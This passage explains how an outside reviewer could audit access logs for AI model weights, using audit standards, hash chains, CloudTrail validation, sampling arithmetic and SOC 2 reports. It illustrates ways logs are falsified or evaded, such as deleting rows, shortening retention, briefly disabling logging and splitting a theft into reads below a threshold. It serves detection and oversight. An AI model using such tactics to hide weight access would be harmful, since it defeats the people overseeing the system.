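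Once the developer has corrected the times, all 12,480 rows could pass this test while 29,460 reads were still missing. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, tells auditors who are looking for omitted items to select from a source that includes them. For example, an auditor can look for unrecorded sales by starting with shipping documents, and for unrecorded purchases by examining payments made after the end of the period, since the company will probably have had to pay the supplier.

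Under the same standard, every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected. No service-account read could appear in a sample drawn from the developer's file, however large the sample. Singleton gives a similar example of an auditor who doubts a list of customers who owe money and tries to compensate by confirming the debts of 80 percent of them. The replies are good evidence about the debts on the list but no evidence about customers missing from it.

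#### Finding a source outside the log

These methods date from a time when most transactions left a separate document. Singleton points out that a paperless system has no source documents to test against, and GAO tells auditors without such documents to rely more on other data tests and on controls. Logs often have this problem because the stored record may be the only trace of a read. Comparing a row of the extract with that record tests whether the row was extracted correctly, but not whether the record is true.

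Singleton considers information independent of the computer system the best evidence, and such information may exist for a weight store. Servers load the weights to run the model, and companies commonly use a separate scheduling program to start these jobs. The reviewer could choose twenty job starts from the scheduler's records and look for the corresponding reads in the file. All twenty would be missing, because service accounts ran the jobs. This would reveal that the query filtered out service accounts, even if the developer had refused to show it.

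Other possible sources include the network equipment's records of data leaving the storage servers and a cloud provider's bill for data transfer. These may show only how much data moved, not who moved it, but a large transfer with no matching row in the extract would still need an explanation. A reviewer can also check for missing rows by planting a test event, which means having someone read the store at a chosen time and then looking for the row. Schneider Downs suggests a similar test, processing a sample transaction and watching it appear on a report.

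Another, quicker check is to look for accounts that should be in the file. Linford & Co suggests that a manager reviewing a list of users should first work out which known users ought to be on it and then see whether they are. The reviewer could likewise ask which service accounts run the developer's public chatbot. If those accounts must read the store whenever a server restarts, but don't appear in three months of reads, the file is incomplete. Finding them there would be much weaker evidence that the file is complete, because an engineer preparing a misleading file would be unlikely to leave out the best-known accounts.

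### Populations biased towards passing

A completeness test can only be as reliable as the source it starts from. Moschella gives the example of a common SOC 2 control that requires a company to promptly close the computer accounts of employees who leave. To test the control, the auditor needs a list of departed employees. The company could take that list from its payroll system or from the ticketing system through which IT staff receive requests to close accounts.

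Suppose 60 people left during the year and the personnel office raised tickets for 57 of them. The IT staff closed those 57 accounts on time. An auditor who works from a list of tickets in the ticketing system will find that the control worked in every case. The other three people still have their accounts, but they are missing from the list because the control starts with a ticket, so the list includes only cases in which the control had already started.

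Moschella therefore prefers the payroll system because it is likely to be less biased. But contractors paid by an agency may not appear on the company's payroll, so the auditor would need another source for them.

The same bias could easily affect a test of weight access. Suppose the developer requires staff to get approval before they read the weights. If the reviewer starts with approved requests and looks for the matching reads, the rule will appear to work, because the test can never include a read that had no request. The reviewer should start with the reads and look for an approval for each one.

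A reviewer who starts with the log may miss some reads. In some systems, the tool that checks for approval also writes the log, so anyone who reaches the storage without using that tool avoids the check and leaves no row in the log. To find those reads, the reviewer would have to start with the storage servers' own records or those of the network. Moschella similarly advises that a company take its list of software releases from as close as possible to the process that releases the software, and that people who can release software not be able to alter the resulting logs.

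Lists of access changes assembled from periodic snapshots can miss brief access. According to Moschella, many systems, including Microsoft's widely used Active Directory, cannot produce a list of changes to people's access. Some companies instead save a weekly list of who has access and compare each list with the next to find the changes. Someone who gains access on a Tuesday and loses it that Thursday may appear in neither list. Moschella recommends avoiding this method mainly because it takes so much time, but for a weight store, missing brief access is the more serious problem, because two days could be long enough to copy a model.

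### Whether the log is precise enough

Suppose the developer corrects all four faults. The new file has 41,940 rows and passes every test, and the outside sources show no missing reads. Of the 41,940 rows, 2,160 have the account name `research-admin`, and nine engineers know that account's password.

These rows are complete, and they are accurate because that account did read the weights at the times shown. But they still may not show who read the weights. AS 1105 addresses this kind of case by separately requiring that information be precise and detailed enough for its purpose. The account name is enough for counting reads or finding out when a large transfer took place, but not for supporting a claim about how many people opened the model.

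The reviewer can look for the missing detail in other records. The logging system may have stored the network address of the computer that made each read, even though the engineer's query did not include it. The developer may also keep the password in a digital vault that records who retrieves it. Both sources are the developer's own records, so they need the same tests as the log. An address identifies a computer, not the person using it, and the vault's records are little help if an engineer wrote the password down.

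If nothing else can distinguish between the nine engineers, the reviewer has to make a less precise statement. GAO lets auditors use imperfect data this way, for example by reporting "at least $430,000 in spending" when they know that some spending is missing. The reviewer could report that someone using the shared account read the weights on 17 February, and that the developer knows of nine people who had the password.

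## IT general controls over logging

A test of a log extract covers only that extract, not next quarter's. Even an extract that passes could be an accurate copy of a table from which somebody had already removed rows. Auditors therefore also test the IT general controls over the logging system, because those controls affect every record in the system and every extract taken from it.

A clean extract isn't evidence that the controls work. PCAOB's *AS 2201* requires auditors to test a control directly, rather than infer that it is effective because they found no errors in the accounts. Suppose 200 engineers at a developer could edit the log last quarter and none did. The extract would pass every test, but the reviewer would have no good reason to trust the next extract.

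A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when competent people with the right authority follow it as written. The auditor also has to test whether they did follow it. The PCAOB ranks the possible tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking staff, observing them, inspecting documents and re-performing the control. To rely on a control for a period, an auditor needs evidence that it worked throughout. For example, if the developer removed engineers' rights to edit the logs on 1 March, the engineers could still have altered January's records in February.

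GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), a manual for auditing the information systems of US federal agencies, has audit steps for most of the controls that a log depends on. It bases the steps on a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and offers them as illustrations, so auditors still have to write their own plan. An auditor who suspects that the general controls are weak can test them first and, if the tests confirm this, skip the controls that depend on them. For example, testing an automatic rule that rejects log entries without an account name would be of little use if any engineer could change the entries afterwards.

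### Who can change or delete the log

Someone who wants to hide a read of the weights can stop the system from recording it, edit or delete the record, or shorten the retention period. Shortening the retention period is easy to overlook. If an administrator cuts it from a year to seven days, the system itself deletes months of records, and a search for deletions made by staff may find nothing.

GAO expects a company to protect its log records and logging tools, and to have a system that alerts staff if anyone changes or deletes records without permission. To test the design, the reviewer reads the permission settings and lists every account that can change or delete the records or the tools, including accounts that could grant themselves the rights to do so.

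To test whether the controls work, the reviewer can have an engineer with ordinary rights try to delete a planted record, and check that the system refuses and sends an alert. This is evidence only for the day of the test, so for the rest of the quarter the reviewer inspects the history of changes to permissions and retention, then picks events known to have happened and checks that their records still exist.

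According to Accounting Today's *TIGTA says IRS must improve cybersecurity log management*, the US Treasury's tax watchdog asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for its audit log summary reports from September to November 2022. The IRS could not provide seven of the 13 reports it should have had.

If an account could delete log records without leaving a trace, the absence of a record is no longer evidence that an event didn't happen. The remaining records may still be useful. The reviewer might be able to show that nobody used the account to delete anything, but only from a separate record that the account could not alter.

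### Changes to logging settings and queries

Developers need to change their logging from time to time, so the control is to test and approve each change before it takes effect. Someone other than the engineer who wants the change should approve it. GAO allows emergency changes to take effect first and go through the usual review shortly afterwards. It also expects companies to compare their live settings with the approved ones and deal with any differences.

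An approval process can be too narrow. For example, it may cover new software but not changes to a tick box in the logging system or to a saved query that only one analyst uses. The approved settings may also be inadequate. GAO notes that complete logging covers every protocol (method of communication) that the system supports and uses. If engineers can read the weight store through both a web interface and a file-sharing protocol, but the approved settings log only the web interface, reads through the file-sharing protocol will go unlogged even when change control works well.

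To test whether change controls operated, the reviewer should take the list of changes from the system's own history, not from approval tickets. Each change should have an approval dated before it was made, unless it was an emergency.

Comparing today's settings with the approved ones is useful, but it misses changes that were later reversed. Suppose an engineer investigating slow storage turns off read logging on one server on 9 February and turns it back on two days later. At the end of March the live settings match the approved ones, but the change history shows two unapproved changes. The reviewer can exclude that server's reads for those two days from any conclusion. Without a history, the reviewer would not know how many gaps the log had, and the log could not support a claim about the whole quarter.

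### Failed or delayed collection

Storage servers often send their records to a central logging system, and the program that sends them can crash or lose its connection. CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces the NIST control for such failures. Under this control, the organisation decides which staff the system must alert and how quickly, and what else should happen.

A developer has to decide whether the weight store should keep serving reads while the log is down. Refusing all reads until logging resumes would keep the log complete. But a logging fault could then prevent the developer from restarting the servers that run its public products, so some developers would probably accept a gap in the log instead.

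The logging system should alert staff when a server that normally sends records every minute has sent none for, say, ten minutes. Relying on an error message to trigger the alert is poor design, because a crashed program may not send one. To test the alert, the reviewer can watch an engineer stop the sending program on one server and time how long the alert takes. The reviewer should also compare quiet periods in the log with the developer's incident records. A quarter without alerts might mean either that collection never failed or that the alerts didn't work.

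Records can also arrive late. If a server loses its connection on 30 March and catches up on 2 April, a query run on 1 April will omit the server's most recent reads even though the query is correct. The gap is easier to detect if each server numbers its records. If a server has reached record 8,390 and the central system has received records only up to 8,114, 276 have yet to arrive.

If a developer has neither working alerts nor numbered records, its log is still evidence of the reads it contains but is poor evidence that no other reads occurred.

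### Clock synchronisation

Computer clocks drift, so companies regularly correct them against a reliable time source. The University of Toronto, for instance, requires systems to compare and synchronise their clocks with an authoritative source when they timestamp audit records. The design of this control depends on which source the company uses, how large an error triggers an alert, and who can change a clock by hand. To test how the control operates, the reviewer compares the clocks on several servers with an independent one and inspects the synchronisation records for the rest of the quarter.

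A small clock error can make an unauthorized read look authorized. Suppose an engineer has permission to read the weights between 14:00 and 15:00, and the server's clock is six minutes slow. A read at 15:04 appears in the log as 14:58, within the permitted hour. The same fault would put a read from just after midnight on 1 April into the previous quarter.

A clock fault doesn't usually remove records from the log, so the reviewer can still count reads. But the fault makes it harder to match the log with network records or to work out the order of events on different servers. GAO mentions that systems may keep their clocks synchronised to within hundreds or tens of milliseconds. A reviewer who only needs to match reads with one-hour permissions could accept a much larger error, except for reads close to the start or end of the hour.

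### Separating the people who run the weights and the logs

An administrator who controls both the weight store and its log could copy the weights and delete the evidence. GAO therefore advises that the administrators of security, networks, databases and operating systems should not maintain the log management tools or review the reports those tools produce.

To test the design, the reviewer compares the list of people who administer the weights with the list of people who administer the logs. Nobody should be on both lists. The reviewer must also look for people with power over both systems, such as whoever controls the developer's main cloud account, and for any AI agents with administrator rights. To test the operation, the reviewer checks who actually did the work during the quarter. For example, a weight administrator may have covered for a colleague on the logging team for a week and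 kept the password.

A small company may have too few staff to separate these jobs. In that case, GAO suggests that a supervisor review the work, or that someone monitor the records afterwards. Monitoring would be weak protection if the administrator could edit those records first, so the company should send a copy somewhere the administrator cannot reach. Open Security Architecture lists a NIST control that calls for storing audit records on a physically different system from the one under audit.

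If three of the forty staff who opened the weights were administrators who could also edit the log, the log is weak evidence about those three. It could still support conclusions about the other thirty-seven, as long as none of the three had edited it to protect them. To draw conclusions about the three, the reviewer would need another source, such as network records of data leaving the building.

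### Benchmarking a saved report

Testing a report from scratch every quarter takes a lot of work. For fully automated controls, the PCAOB permits benchmarking, in which auditors test a control once to set a baseline and rely on that test in later years as long as the control hasn't changed. This is permitted because fatigue and carelessness don't affect an automated control. Audit firms treat saved reports in a similar way.

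The auditor must verify that the control has not changed since the baseline. The general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. Otherwise, someone could change the program after the first test and restore it before the next.

For a weight-access report, the reviewer might read the saved query line by line in January, compare its results with the full table, and record the query's hash. In April, the reviewer calculates the hash again. If the hashes match, the query's text has not changed, and the reviewer can test the change controls instead of repeating January's work.

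An unchanged query can start to give wrong results even if the developer keeps all its records in the same table. The PCAOB gives the example of an automated interest calculation that depends on a separate table of rates. It also describes a control that was designed for a file of positive amounts and stops working when negative ones appear. Similarly, a log query might identify staff accounts by the prefix `emp-`. If the developer buys a smaller company whose account names begin with `x-`, the query will leave out the new staff.

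The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software that the customer cannot modify. A developer's in-house logging tools would be less suitable for benchmarking, because its engineers can rewrite them at any time.

There is no fixed deadline for setting a new baseline. Protiviti (2022), a consulting firm, considers three years generally appropriate, but warns that auditors typically cannot benchmark controls in some high-risk areas, such as revenue. The PCAOB's factors include the consequences of an error. A log that may contain the only evidence of a theft seems closer in risk to revenue than to a minor report, so a reviewer should probably test it in full at least once a year.

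### Hash chains

Permissions make it harder to alter a log. A hash chain helps a reviewer find out whether somebody altered it anyway. The logging system calculates a value for each record from the record itself and the value before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, h(i−1) is the previous record's hash, and h(i) is the new record's hash. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and all earlier ones.

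SHA-256 values are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a simpler rule: multiply the previous value by 31, add the new record, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 100. Each record is an account number followed by three digits for the gigabytes read, so 27400 means account 27 read 400 gigabytes.

| Record | As a number | Original value | Value after someone changes record 2 to 27004 |
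|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Account 14 reads 2 GB | 14002 | 153 | 153 |
| 2. Account 27 reads 400 GB | 27400 | 239 | 840 |
| 3. Account 14 reads 5 GB | 14005 | 477 | 165 |

For record 1, 31 × 100 + 14002 is 17,102, which leaves a remainder of 153 when divided by 997. If an engineer changes the amount in record 2 from 400 gigabytes to 4, the values for records 2 and 3 both change, even though record 3 itself is the same as before. Deleting record 2 would give a final value of 802.

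The engineer could recalculate the later values and store those instead. The log would then be consistent and end in 165, so someone outside the company's reach must hold the latest value. If the developer sent 477 to the reviewer before the change, the reviewer can recalculate the chain from the records, get 165 and know that something has changed.

The rule in this example would be useless in practice because someone could falsify a record without changing the final value. Replacing record 2 with 26403, which attributes a 403-gigabyte read to account 26, still gives 239 and leaves the final value at 477. SHA-256 does not have this weakness.

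The timing also matters, because the company can rewrite any record until it hands over a value that covers that record. If the company sends the latest value at midnight, an engineer has 15 hours to alter the record of a read at 9 a.m.

To check one record against the latest value in a simple chain, a reviewer needs every later record. A Merkle tree avoids this. The system hashes every record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains. To prove that a record belongs to the tree, the developer supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on audit trails for AI agents, notes that the size of this proof grows with the logarithm of the number of records. For the 41,940 reads in the invented quarter, a proof would need at most 16 hashes. A developer could therefore let a reviewer check selected rows without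 disclosing the others.

### Log validation and write-once storage at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) links its logs in a similar way. Its CloudTrail service delivers log files that record activity in a customer's cloud account. As AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains, CloudTrail calculates a SHA-256 hash for every log file. Each hour it delivers a digest file containing the hashes of that hour's log files and the digital signature of the previous digest. CloudTrail signs every digest with a private key, and the customer checks the signature with the matching public key.

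AWS provides a command for the validation. It checks the signature on a digest, compares the log files with their hashes, and works backwards through the earlier digests. If a digest is missing or invalid, the output shows the period that the command could not validate.

Validation detects changes but does not prevent them. CloudTrail stores the digests in a separate folder of the same storage area as the logs, so an administrator of that area may be able to delete both. The validation command would show that logs were missing but could not recover them.

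Someone can also turn the feature off. According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, it is on by default for new logs set up through the web console, but customers who use the command line have to select it. Turning it on produces the digests but does not check the logs against them. The reviewer should therefore find out whether the feature was on for the whole quarter, and then run the validation.

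Write-once storage protects files from deletion. Prowler, a cloud security tool, recommends protecting CloudTrail's digests with Amazon's Object Lock, which prevents deletion for a set period, or with a setting that requires a second proof of identity before deletion. In Object Lock's governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete a file early. In compliance mode, no user in the customer's account can delete the file or shorten the period, although closing the account would eventually remove it.

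A reviewer should ask which mode the developer uses. NIST guidance, reproduced on myctrl.tools, draws a similar distinction for physical media. A recordable disc counts as write-once, but a USB drive with a write-protect switch does not, because someone can flip the switch. Governance mode is closer to the USB drive.

### False or missing records in a sealed log

Hash chains and write-once storage can show that nobody changed the records after the system sealed them, but not that the system recorded every event or recorded it accurately. Under the NIST guidance, the write-once control does not apply to records before they enter the audit trail, and CloudTrail's validation begins only when the service delivers a log file.

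By default, CloudTrail does not record reads of individual files in storage. If the developer never turned this recording on, validation could succeed for every hour of the quarter even though the log contained no reads of the weights. And if an intruder altered a storage server so that it reported 4 gigabytes when it had sent 400, the chain would preserve the false figure. AWS suggests that a customer can use a validated log to assert that particular credentials performed a specific action, but this is reasonable only if the log was correct when it was written.

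Researchers have long accepted a limit of this kind. Early methods protected only the entries a computer had written before an intruder took it over. For example, the computer can change its secret key after each entry and destroy the old one. An intruder who arrives at noon can forge entries from then on but cannot alter the morning's entries without detection. Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. *Agent Flight Recorder* adopts the same limit, even though it anchors its records on a blockchain.

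In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) designed the cryptography and the rest of the logging system together to make sealing faster. Their system uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the core of the Linux operating system. Speed affects completeness because a busy server may drop events if its logging program cannot keep up.

*Agent Flight Recorder* also objects that CloudTrail's validation depends on trusting AWS, which would be a problem if AWS were a party to the dispute. This objection matters little when a developer unrelated to AWS rents storage from it, but it would be serious if the developer ran its own cloud and held the signing key. In that case, the developer could send its hashes to a public log or a time-stamping service, but the reviewer would have to trust the operator of that service or log.

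### When the evidence about controls also comes from the company

Most tests of a control rely on more information from the company. The reviewer needs a list of administrators to see who can delete log entries, and change tickets to see who approved a new query. Both are entity-produced information, which GAO tells auditors to assess before using it to test a control. But the list of administrators comes from a system that has its own administrators, and checking their rights would require another list, so the checks could continue indefinitely.

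The reviewer can watch someone open the permission settings on the live system instead of accepting an exported list. GAO considers observation highly reliable, but only for the moment when the auditor is there.

Reperformance means the auditor carries out the control independently. If the developer's security team compares the live logging settings with the approved ones every week, the reviewer can make the same comparison and see whether the team missed anything. The reviewer can also recalculate a hash chain on a separate computer. CloudTrail uses openly available algorithms, and AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* explains how customers can build their own validation tools, so the reviewer need not use the developer's software or Amazon's.

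The third way is to use a source outside the company. Auditors can ask for a confirmation, which the PCAOB defines as a direct written communication to the auditor from the confirming party. A cloud provider could confirm which accounts changed the logging settings during the quarter. Hash values that the reviewer received at the time are also useful, because the developer can no longer alter them.

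Suppose the developer exports a list of six people who can change the log, and the reviewer watches an engineer open the live settings, which show the same six. The cloud provider then confirms that seven accounts could change the log during the quarter. The seventh lost that access on 20 March, a week before the reviewer arrived. The exported list was accurate on the day of the visit but incomplete for the quarter.

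GAO lets auditors vary how much they check information according to its type and its importance to the test. A ticket for renaming a column in a report needs little checking. The list of log administrators needs much more, because the reviewer relies on it when deciding which other records to trust. The reviewer can reasonably stop when several records agree and the people who keep them cannot alter one another's. If one administrator can alter them all, their agreement means little, and the reviewer needs evidence from outside the company.

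## What a sample drawn from a log can detect

An auditor can read a log entry in a second but may need much longer to find out whether anybody authorised the event, so auditors often check a sample of events and draw a conclusion about the rest. For yes-or-no questions, they use attribute sampling. The auditor picks n events at random, checks whether each was authorised, and counts those that were not, which are called deviations.

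If a share p of all events broke the rule, each event the auditor picks has a probability of 1 − p of being in order. The probability that all n are in order is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one deviation is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 5% of the reads of a weight store were unauthorised and a reviewer checks 60 reads. The probability that all 60 were authorised is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so the reviewer has about a 95% chance of finding at least one unauthorised read. If only one read in a thousand was unauthorised, that chance falls to about 6%, and the reviewer would have to check 2,995 reads to bring it back to 95%.

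According to the PCAOB's sampling standard, the number of items in a population has virtually no effect on the sample size an auditor needs, unless the population is very small. A sample of 60 reads gives the same 95% chance of detecting a 5% rate in a log of 12,000 rows or 12 million. The formula slightly understates this chance because it ignores that an auditor never picks the same event twice. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) treats the difference as generally small unless the sample is more than a tenth of the population.

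The formula also assumes that the auditor picks at random. Many firms allow haphazard selection, in which auditors choose items by eye and try not to favour any. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a 2023 review of seven large UK audit firms by the regulator, the FRC, warned that this carries a greater risk of bias. It also found that some audit teams had recorded haphazard selections as random. A reviewer with an electronic log can instead use a spreadsheet to generate random row numbers. The reviewer should choose the rows only after receiving the file, because a developer that knew the sixty rows in advance could make sure they had approvals.

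### Sample sizes in practice

To set a sample size, auditors choose a confidence level and a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviations they would accept without changing their view of the control. At 95% confidence, a sample with no deviations means that if the true rate were at the tolerable limit, the auditor would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. People often read this as a 95% probability that the control is working well, which is a stronger claim.

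For controls that operate more often than weekly, GAO suggests testing 45 items if the auditor expects no deviations, based on a tolerable deviation rate of 5% and 90% confidence. When auditors test whether an agency complied with the law, the minimum is 32 items if the agency's compliance controls are effective and 58 if they are not.

Large private firms use similar numbers. In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed six firms and calculated from their answers that samples for testing controls would range from 22 to 59 items. The firms usually planned for no deviations and tolerated deviation rates of 5% to 10%. The FRC found a range of 10 to 60 items for controls that operate several times a day. One of the seven firms it covered did not base its sample sizes on a statistical model.

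In SOC 1 and SOC 2 examinations, Linford & Co starts with a sample of 25 items for populations of 250 or more, if it expects no deviations. Samples for testing information produced by the audited company can be smaller. The FRC describes a case in which an auditor tests 40 items to reach a conclusion about an account balance but only 15 to test the completeness of the underlying report.

The table applies the formula to some of these sample sizes. The last column shows the chance that the sample includes one particular row from the developer's file of 12,480 reads.

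| Events checked | Where the number comes from | Chance of a deviation if 5% break the rule | Chance if 0.1% break the rule | Chance of picking one particular row |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | FRC's example for a company's report | 54% | 1.5% | 0.12% |
| 25 | Linford & Co's starting sample | 72% | 2.5% | 0.20% |
| 45 | GAO's sample for frequent controls | 90% | 4.4% | 0.36% |
| 60 | PCAOB's worked example | 95% | 5.8% | 0.48% |
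| 2,995 | The formula, for a rate of 0.1% | Almost 100% | 95% | 24% |

Auditors disagree about what to do when they find a deviation in a sample. Linford & Co extends its sample from 25 to 40 after one deviation and to 60 after a second, and concludes that the control has failed if it finds a third. GAO considers extending a sample generally inappropriate unless the auditor planned for it in advance, and tells auditors not to use the ordinary tables to evaluate the extended sample.

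Each extension gives a poor control another chance to pass, which supports GAO's caution. If 8.8% of events break the rule, a sample of 25 will contain no deviations about 10% of the time. With the two extensions, the control will pass more than 17% of the time. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that it typically does not extend its samples because it would probably find more deviations.

### One unauthorised read among 12,480

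Suppose exactly one of the 12,480 rows in the developer's file records an unauthorised read. A reviewer who checks 60 rows has a 0.48% chance of picking it. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to check 11,856 rows, which is 95% of the file.

A larger sample would not help much unless it covered nearly the whole file. An auditor who finds no deviations in 500 items can conclude with 95% confidence only that the deviation rate is no higher than 0.6%, according to the AICPA figures reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*. In this file, 0.6% is about 75 reads.

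A reviewer cannot find an unauthorised read that is missing from the file, however large the sample. But even if the twelve rows the engineer deleted had been unauthorised reads and had stayed in the file, a sample of 60 would have had only a 5.6% chance of including at least one of them. A reviewer who relied on the sample would probably have missed them anyway.

Sampling is much better at finding faults that affect many rows. The time-zone error in the same file changed every row, so the reviewer could have found it by checking one row against the stored record.

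### Sampling from an outside list

The same arithmetic applies when the reviewer tests completeness by taking events from an outside record and looking for them in the log. Suppose a separate scheduling program lists 400 jobs that must have read the weights during the quarter. The reviewer picks 40 at random and looks for the matching reads in the log.

Suppose the developer has restored the service-account reads, but the log still lacks the reads for 20 of the 400 jobs, or 5%. The formula gives an 87% chance that at least one of the 20 is among the 40 jobs the reviewer looks up. The exact figure is about 88%, because the reviewer does not look up the same job twice.

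If the log is missing the read for only one of the 400 jobs, a sample of 40 has a 10% chance of including that job. A test that finds all 40 reads is good evidence that the log has no widespread fault, such as a server that never sent its records, but poor evidence that nobody removed a single record.

The result also applies only to the kind of event on the outside list. If an engineer copied the weights by hand, without using the scheduler, that read is not among the 400, and the reviewer could look up every job without learning that the read was missing from the log. Finding an outside record that covers such reads is a separate problem.

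### Examining every row

Auditors do not have to sample. Paragraph .24 of the PCAOB's AS 1105 gives three examples of when they might examine a whole population: when it consists of a few large items, when the risk is significant and other ways of selecting items would not provide enough evidence, and when they can automate the test effectively. A weight-access log often fits the third example and arguably the second.

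For example, if the developer keeps its approvals in a database, a program can check whether each of the 12,480 reads has an approval that names the same account and model and covers the time of the read. This takes seconds, and another million rows would add little to the reviewer's work.

Most of the work comes after the program has run. The PCAOB noted in its 2024 amendments that such analysis may return dozens or even hundreds of items for the auditor to investigate. Suppose the program finds approvals for 12,231 reads and none for the other 249. Of these, 180 belong to an engineer whose approval is under her old account name, 68 took place a few minutes after an approval expired, and one has no explanation.

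The Board allows auditors to investigate such items as a group in some cases. In its example, customers' payments differ from their invoices because exchange rates moved, and the company has accounted for the differences correctly. The reviewer could group the 180 reads after confirming that both account names belong to the same engineer and that her approval covered every read. Grouping the 68 late reads would be riskier. Most of them probably came from people who were slow to finish, but one could have come from a thief who waited for a colleague's session to end. The reviewer should at least look at the account, destination and volume for each late read.

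If the approvals are genuine and the program works, checking every row in the file will flag a single unauthorised read among 12,480. A sample of 60 would miss it more than 99% of the time.

Tests can miss problems even among the recorded events. The PCAOB uses the term nonsampling risk for the possibility that an auditor tests every item and still misses a serious error, for instance because the test was unsuitable. An engineer with a valid approval could copy the weights for a competitor, and the program would match the read to the approval. Somebody could also create an approval after the read and backdate it.

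The test also cannot cover events that are missing from the file. In the invented example, the stored table held 41,940 reads, so checking the whole delivered file would cover only about 30% of them. The reviewer could truthfully report having checked every row, and a reader might easily conclude that the reviewer had checked every read.

Commenters on the PCAOB's 2024 amendments asked whether auditors who analyse a whole population and find no exceptions need to do anything more. The Board declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary, but said that an auditor who matches all of a company's invoiced and shipped quantities may also need to examine a sample of purchase orders and cash receipts, which come from outside the company. In the reviewer's case, the log and the approvals both come from the developer, so a perfect match shows only that the developer's records agree with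 each other.

If both records are electronic and share a job number, the reviewer can also look up all 400 scheduled jobs instead of 40, which would raise the chance of noticing one missing read from 10% to 100%. Sampling is still useful when somebody has to compare records by hand. Even the firms in the FRC's review that were moving away from sampling expected to keep using it to test whether information from the companies they audit is reliable.

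### Tolerable error rates and single events

Auditors can accept some deviations because they are usually looking for errors large enough to affect the accounts as a whole. The PCAOB suggests that a tolerable rate of 5%, or possibly less, may be reasonable when an auditor wants strong evidence from the sample, and 10% or more when other tests will contribute. It notes that a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper. A 5% rate of missing approvals would therefore normally lead to a lower rate of errors in the accounts, and many of those errors would be small.

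For the developer's file, a tolerable rate of 5% means accepting up to 624 unauthorised reads. That limit could be sensible for checking whether staff generally follow the approval procedure, but it makes no sense for checking whether anyone stole the model, because one read could be enough.

The two questions also lead to different responses when the reviewer finds one unauthorised read in a sample of 60. The best estimate of the rate in the file is 1.7%, well below 5%. Under GAO's tables, an auditor who finds one deviation in 45 items may still rely on the control to some extent. But whatever the rate, somebody opened the weights without permission, and the reviewer has to find out who did it and what they took. The PCAOB likewise requires auditors to consider the nature and cause of deviations as well as their number, and an irregularity ordinarily calls for a broader response than an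 error does.

Under the sampling standard, auditors should also examine any item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, such as one that could by itself contain an error as large as the total they are willing to tolerate. They can often find these items in accounts by looking for the largest amounts, but almost any row in a weight-access log could matter on its own, so the same rule suggests examining every row.

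If the approvals are on paper and checking them all would take too long, the reviewer could examine every large read and sample the rest. GAO allows auditors to combine the two results into a conclusion about the whole population. Suppose a copy of the weights takes up 400 gigabytes and the reviewer examines every read of more than 100 gigabytes. If a thief takes the whole file at once, the reviewer will examine that read. If the thief takes it in 400 reads of one gigabyte each, a sample of 60 has about an 86% chance of including at least one of them. But a thief who knows or guesses the limit can take the file in five reads of 80 gigabytes, which reduces the chance to 2.4%.

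## What a SOC 2 report shows about a company's logs

A developer that doesn't want a reviewer to sample its log may offer a SOC 2 report instead. The service auditor's opinion covers the company's controls over a defined system, not the log itself. The reviewer must therefore check whether the auditor tested the controls that the log depends on, and whether the tests covered the right systems and months.

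Auditors restrict who may use these reports, but some are on the public web. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) covers the platform used to test AI models at METR, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. Prog Leasing's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers a US service that lets shoppers lease goods from retailers, and ATPI's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers a travel company's booking system. None of the three organizations is an AI developer, but a developer's report would have the same structure.

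### The parts of a report

Management's assertion is the company's own statement that it has described its system fairly and that its controls are suitable. The auditor's opinion covers the same points and is the part that gives an outsider assurance.

The company also writes the system description, which sets the boundary of the examination. METR's description covers its production platform but not its non-production accounts or the sandboxes where developers try things out. METR's auditor gives an opinion on whether the description meets the AICPA's criteria, but warns that a description written for many kinds of reader may omit things that matter to a particular reader.

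A Type 2 report also lists the auditor's tests and their results. In Prog Leasing's report the list takes up about 160 pages, and each row gives a control, the test and the result. The auditor, A-LIGN, checked 25 new hires and found that 3 had not acknowledged the code of conduct, which the company required them to do. A-LIGN still gave a clean opinion, meaning one without reservations, so the reviewer should read these rows as well as the opinion.

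That is proper, because the auditor judges whether the controls together meet the criteria "in all material respects". But a reviewer would want to know if 12% of the people reading model weights had no approval, and could not learn it from the opinion alone. Prog Leasing's management responds to the exceptions in a final section, which A-LIGN did not examine.

All three auditors limit the use of their reports to groups such as customers, business partners and regulators who understand the system. An outside reviewer who belongs to none of these groups should confirm with the developer and its auditor whether the reviewer may rely on the report.

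### One date or a period

METR has a Type 1 report on its controls as of August 1, 2025. The auditor concluded that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date", but did not test whether they did. The auditor signed the report on December 16, and METR disclosed that its main internal service had changed since the examination date.

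Although the engineer turned off read logging on one server from 9 to 11 February, a Type 1 report as of 31 March could correctly describe the logging control as well designed. A Type 2 report covering the quarter might reveal the gap, but only if the auditor looked at the history of the setting. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) gives a similar example about rules that protect a company's code. A weak auditor checks that the rules are on, while a better one looks for evidence that they stayed on throughout the period, because people can turn them off.

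Type 2 reports cover periods of different lengths. Prog Leasing's covers a year, while ATPI's covers three months, from December 1, 2024 to February 28, 2025. If a reviewer were examining January through March 2025, a report with ATPI's dates would not cover March. A short period also gives the auditor less to test. If a company reviews staff access every quarter, a three-month report may include only one review.

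### The criteria for access, monitoring and change

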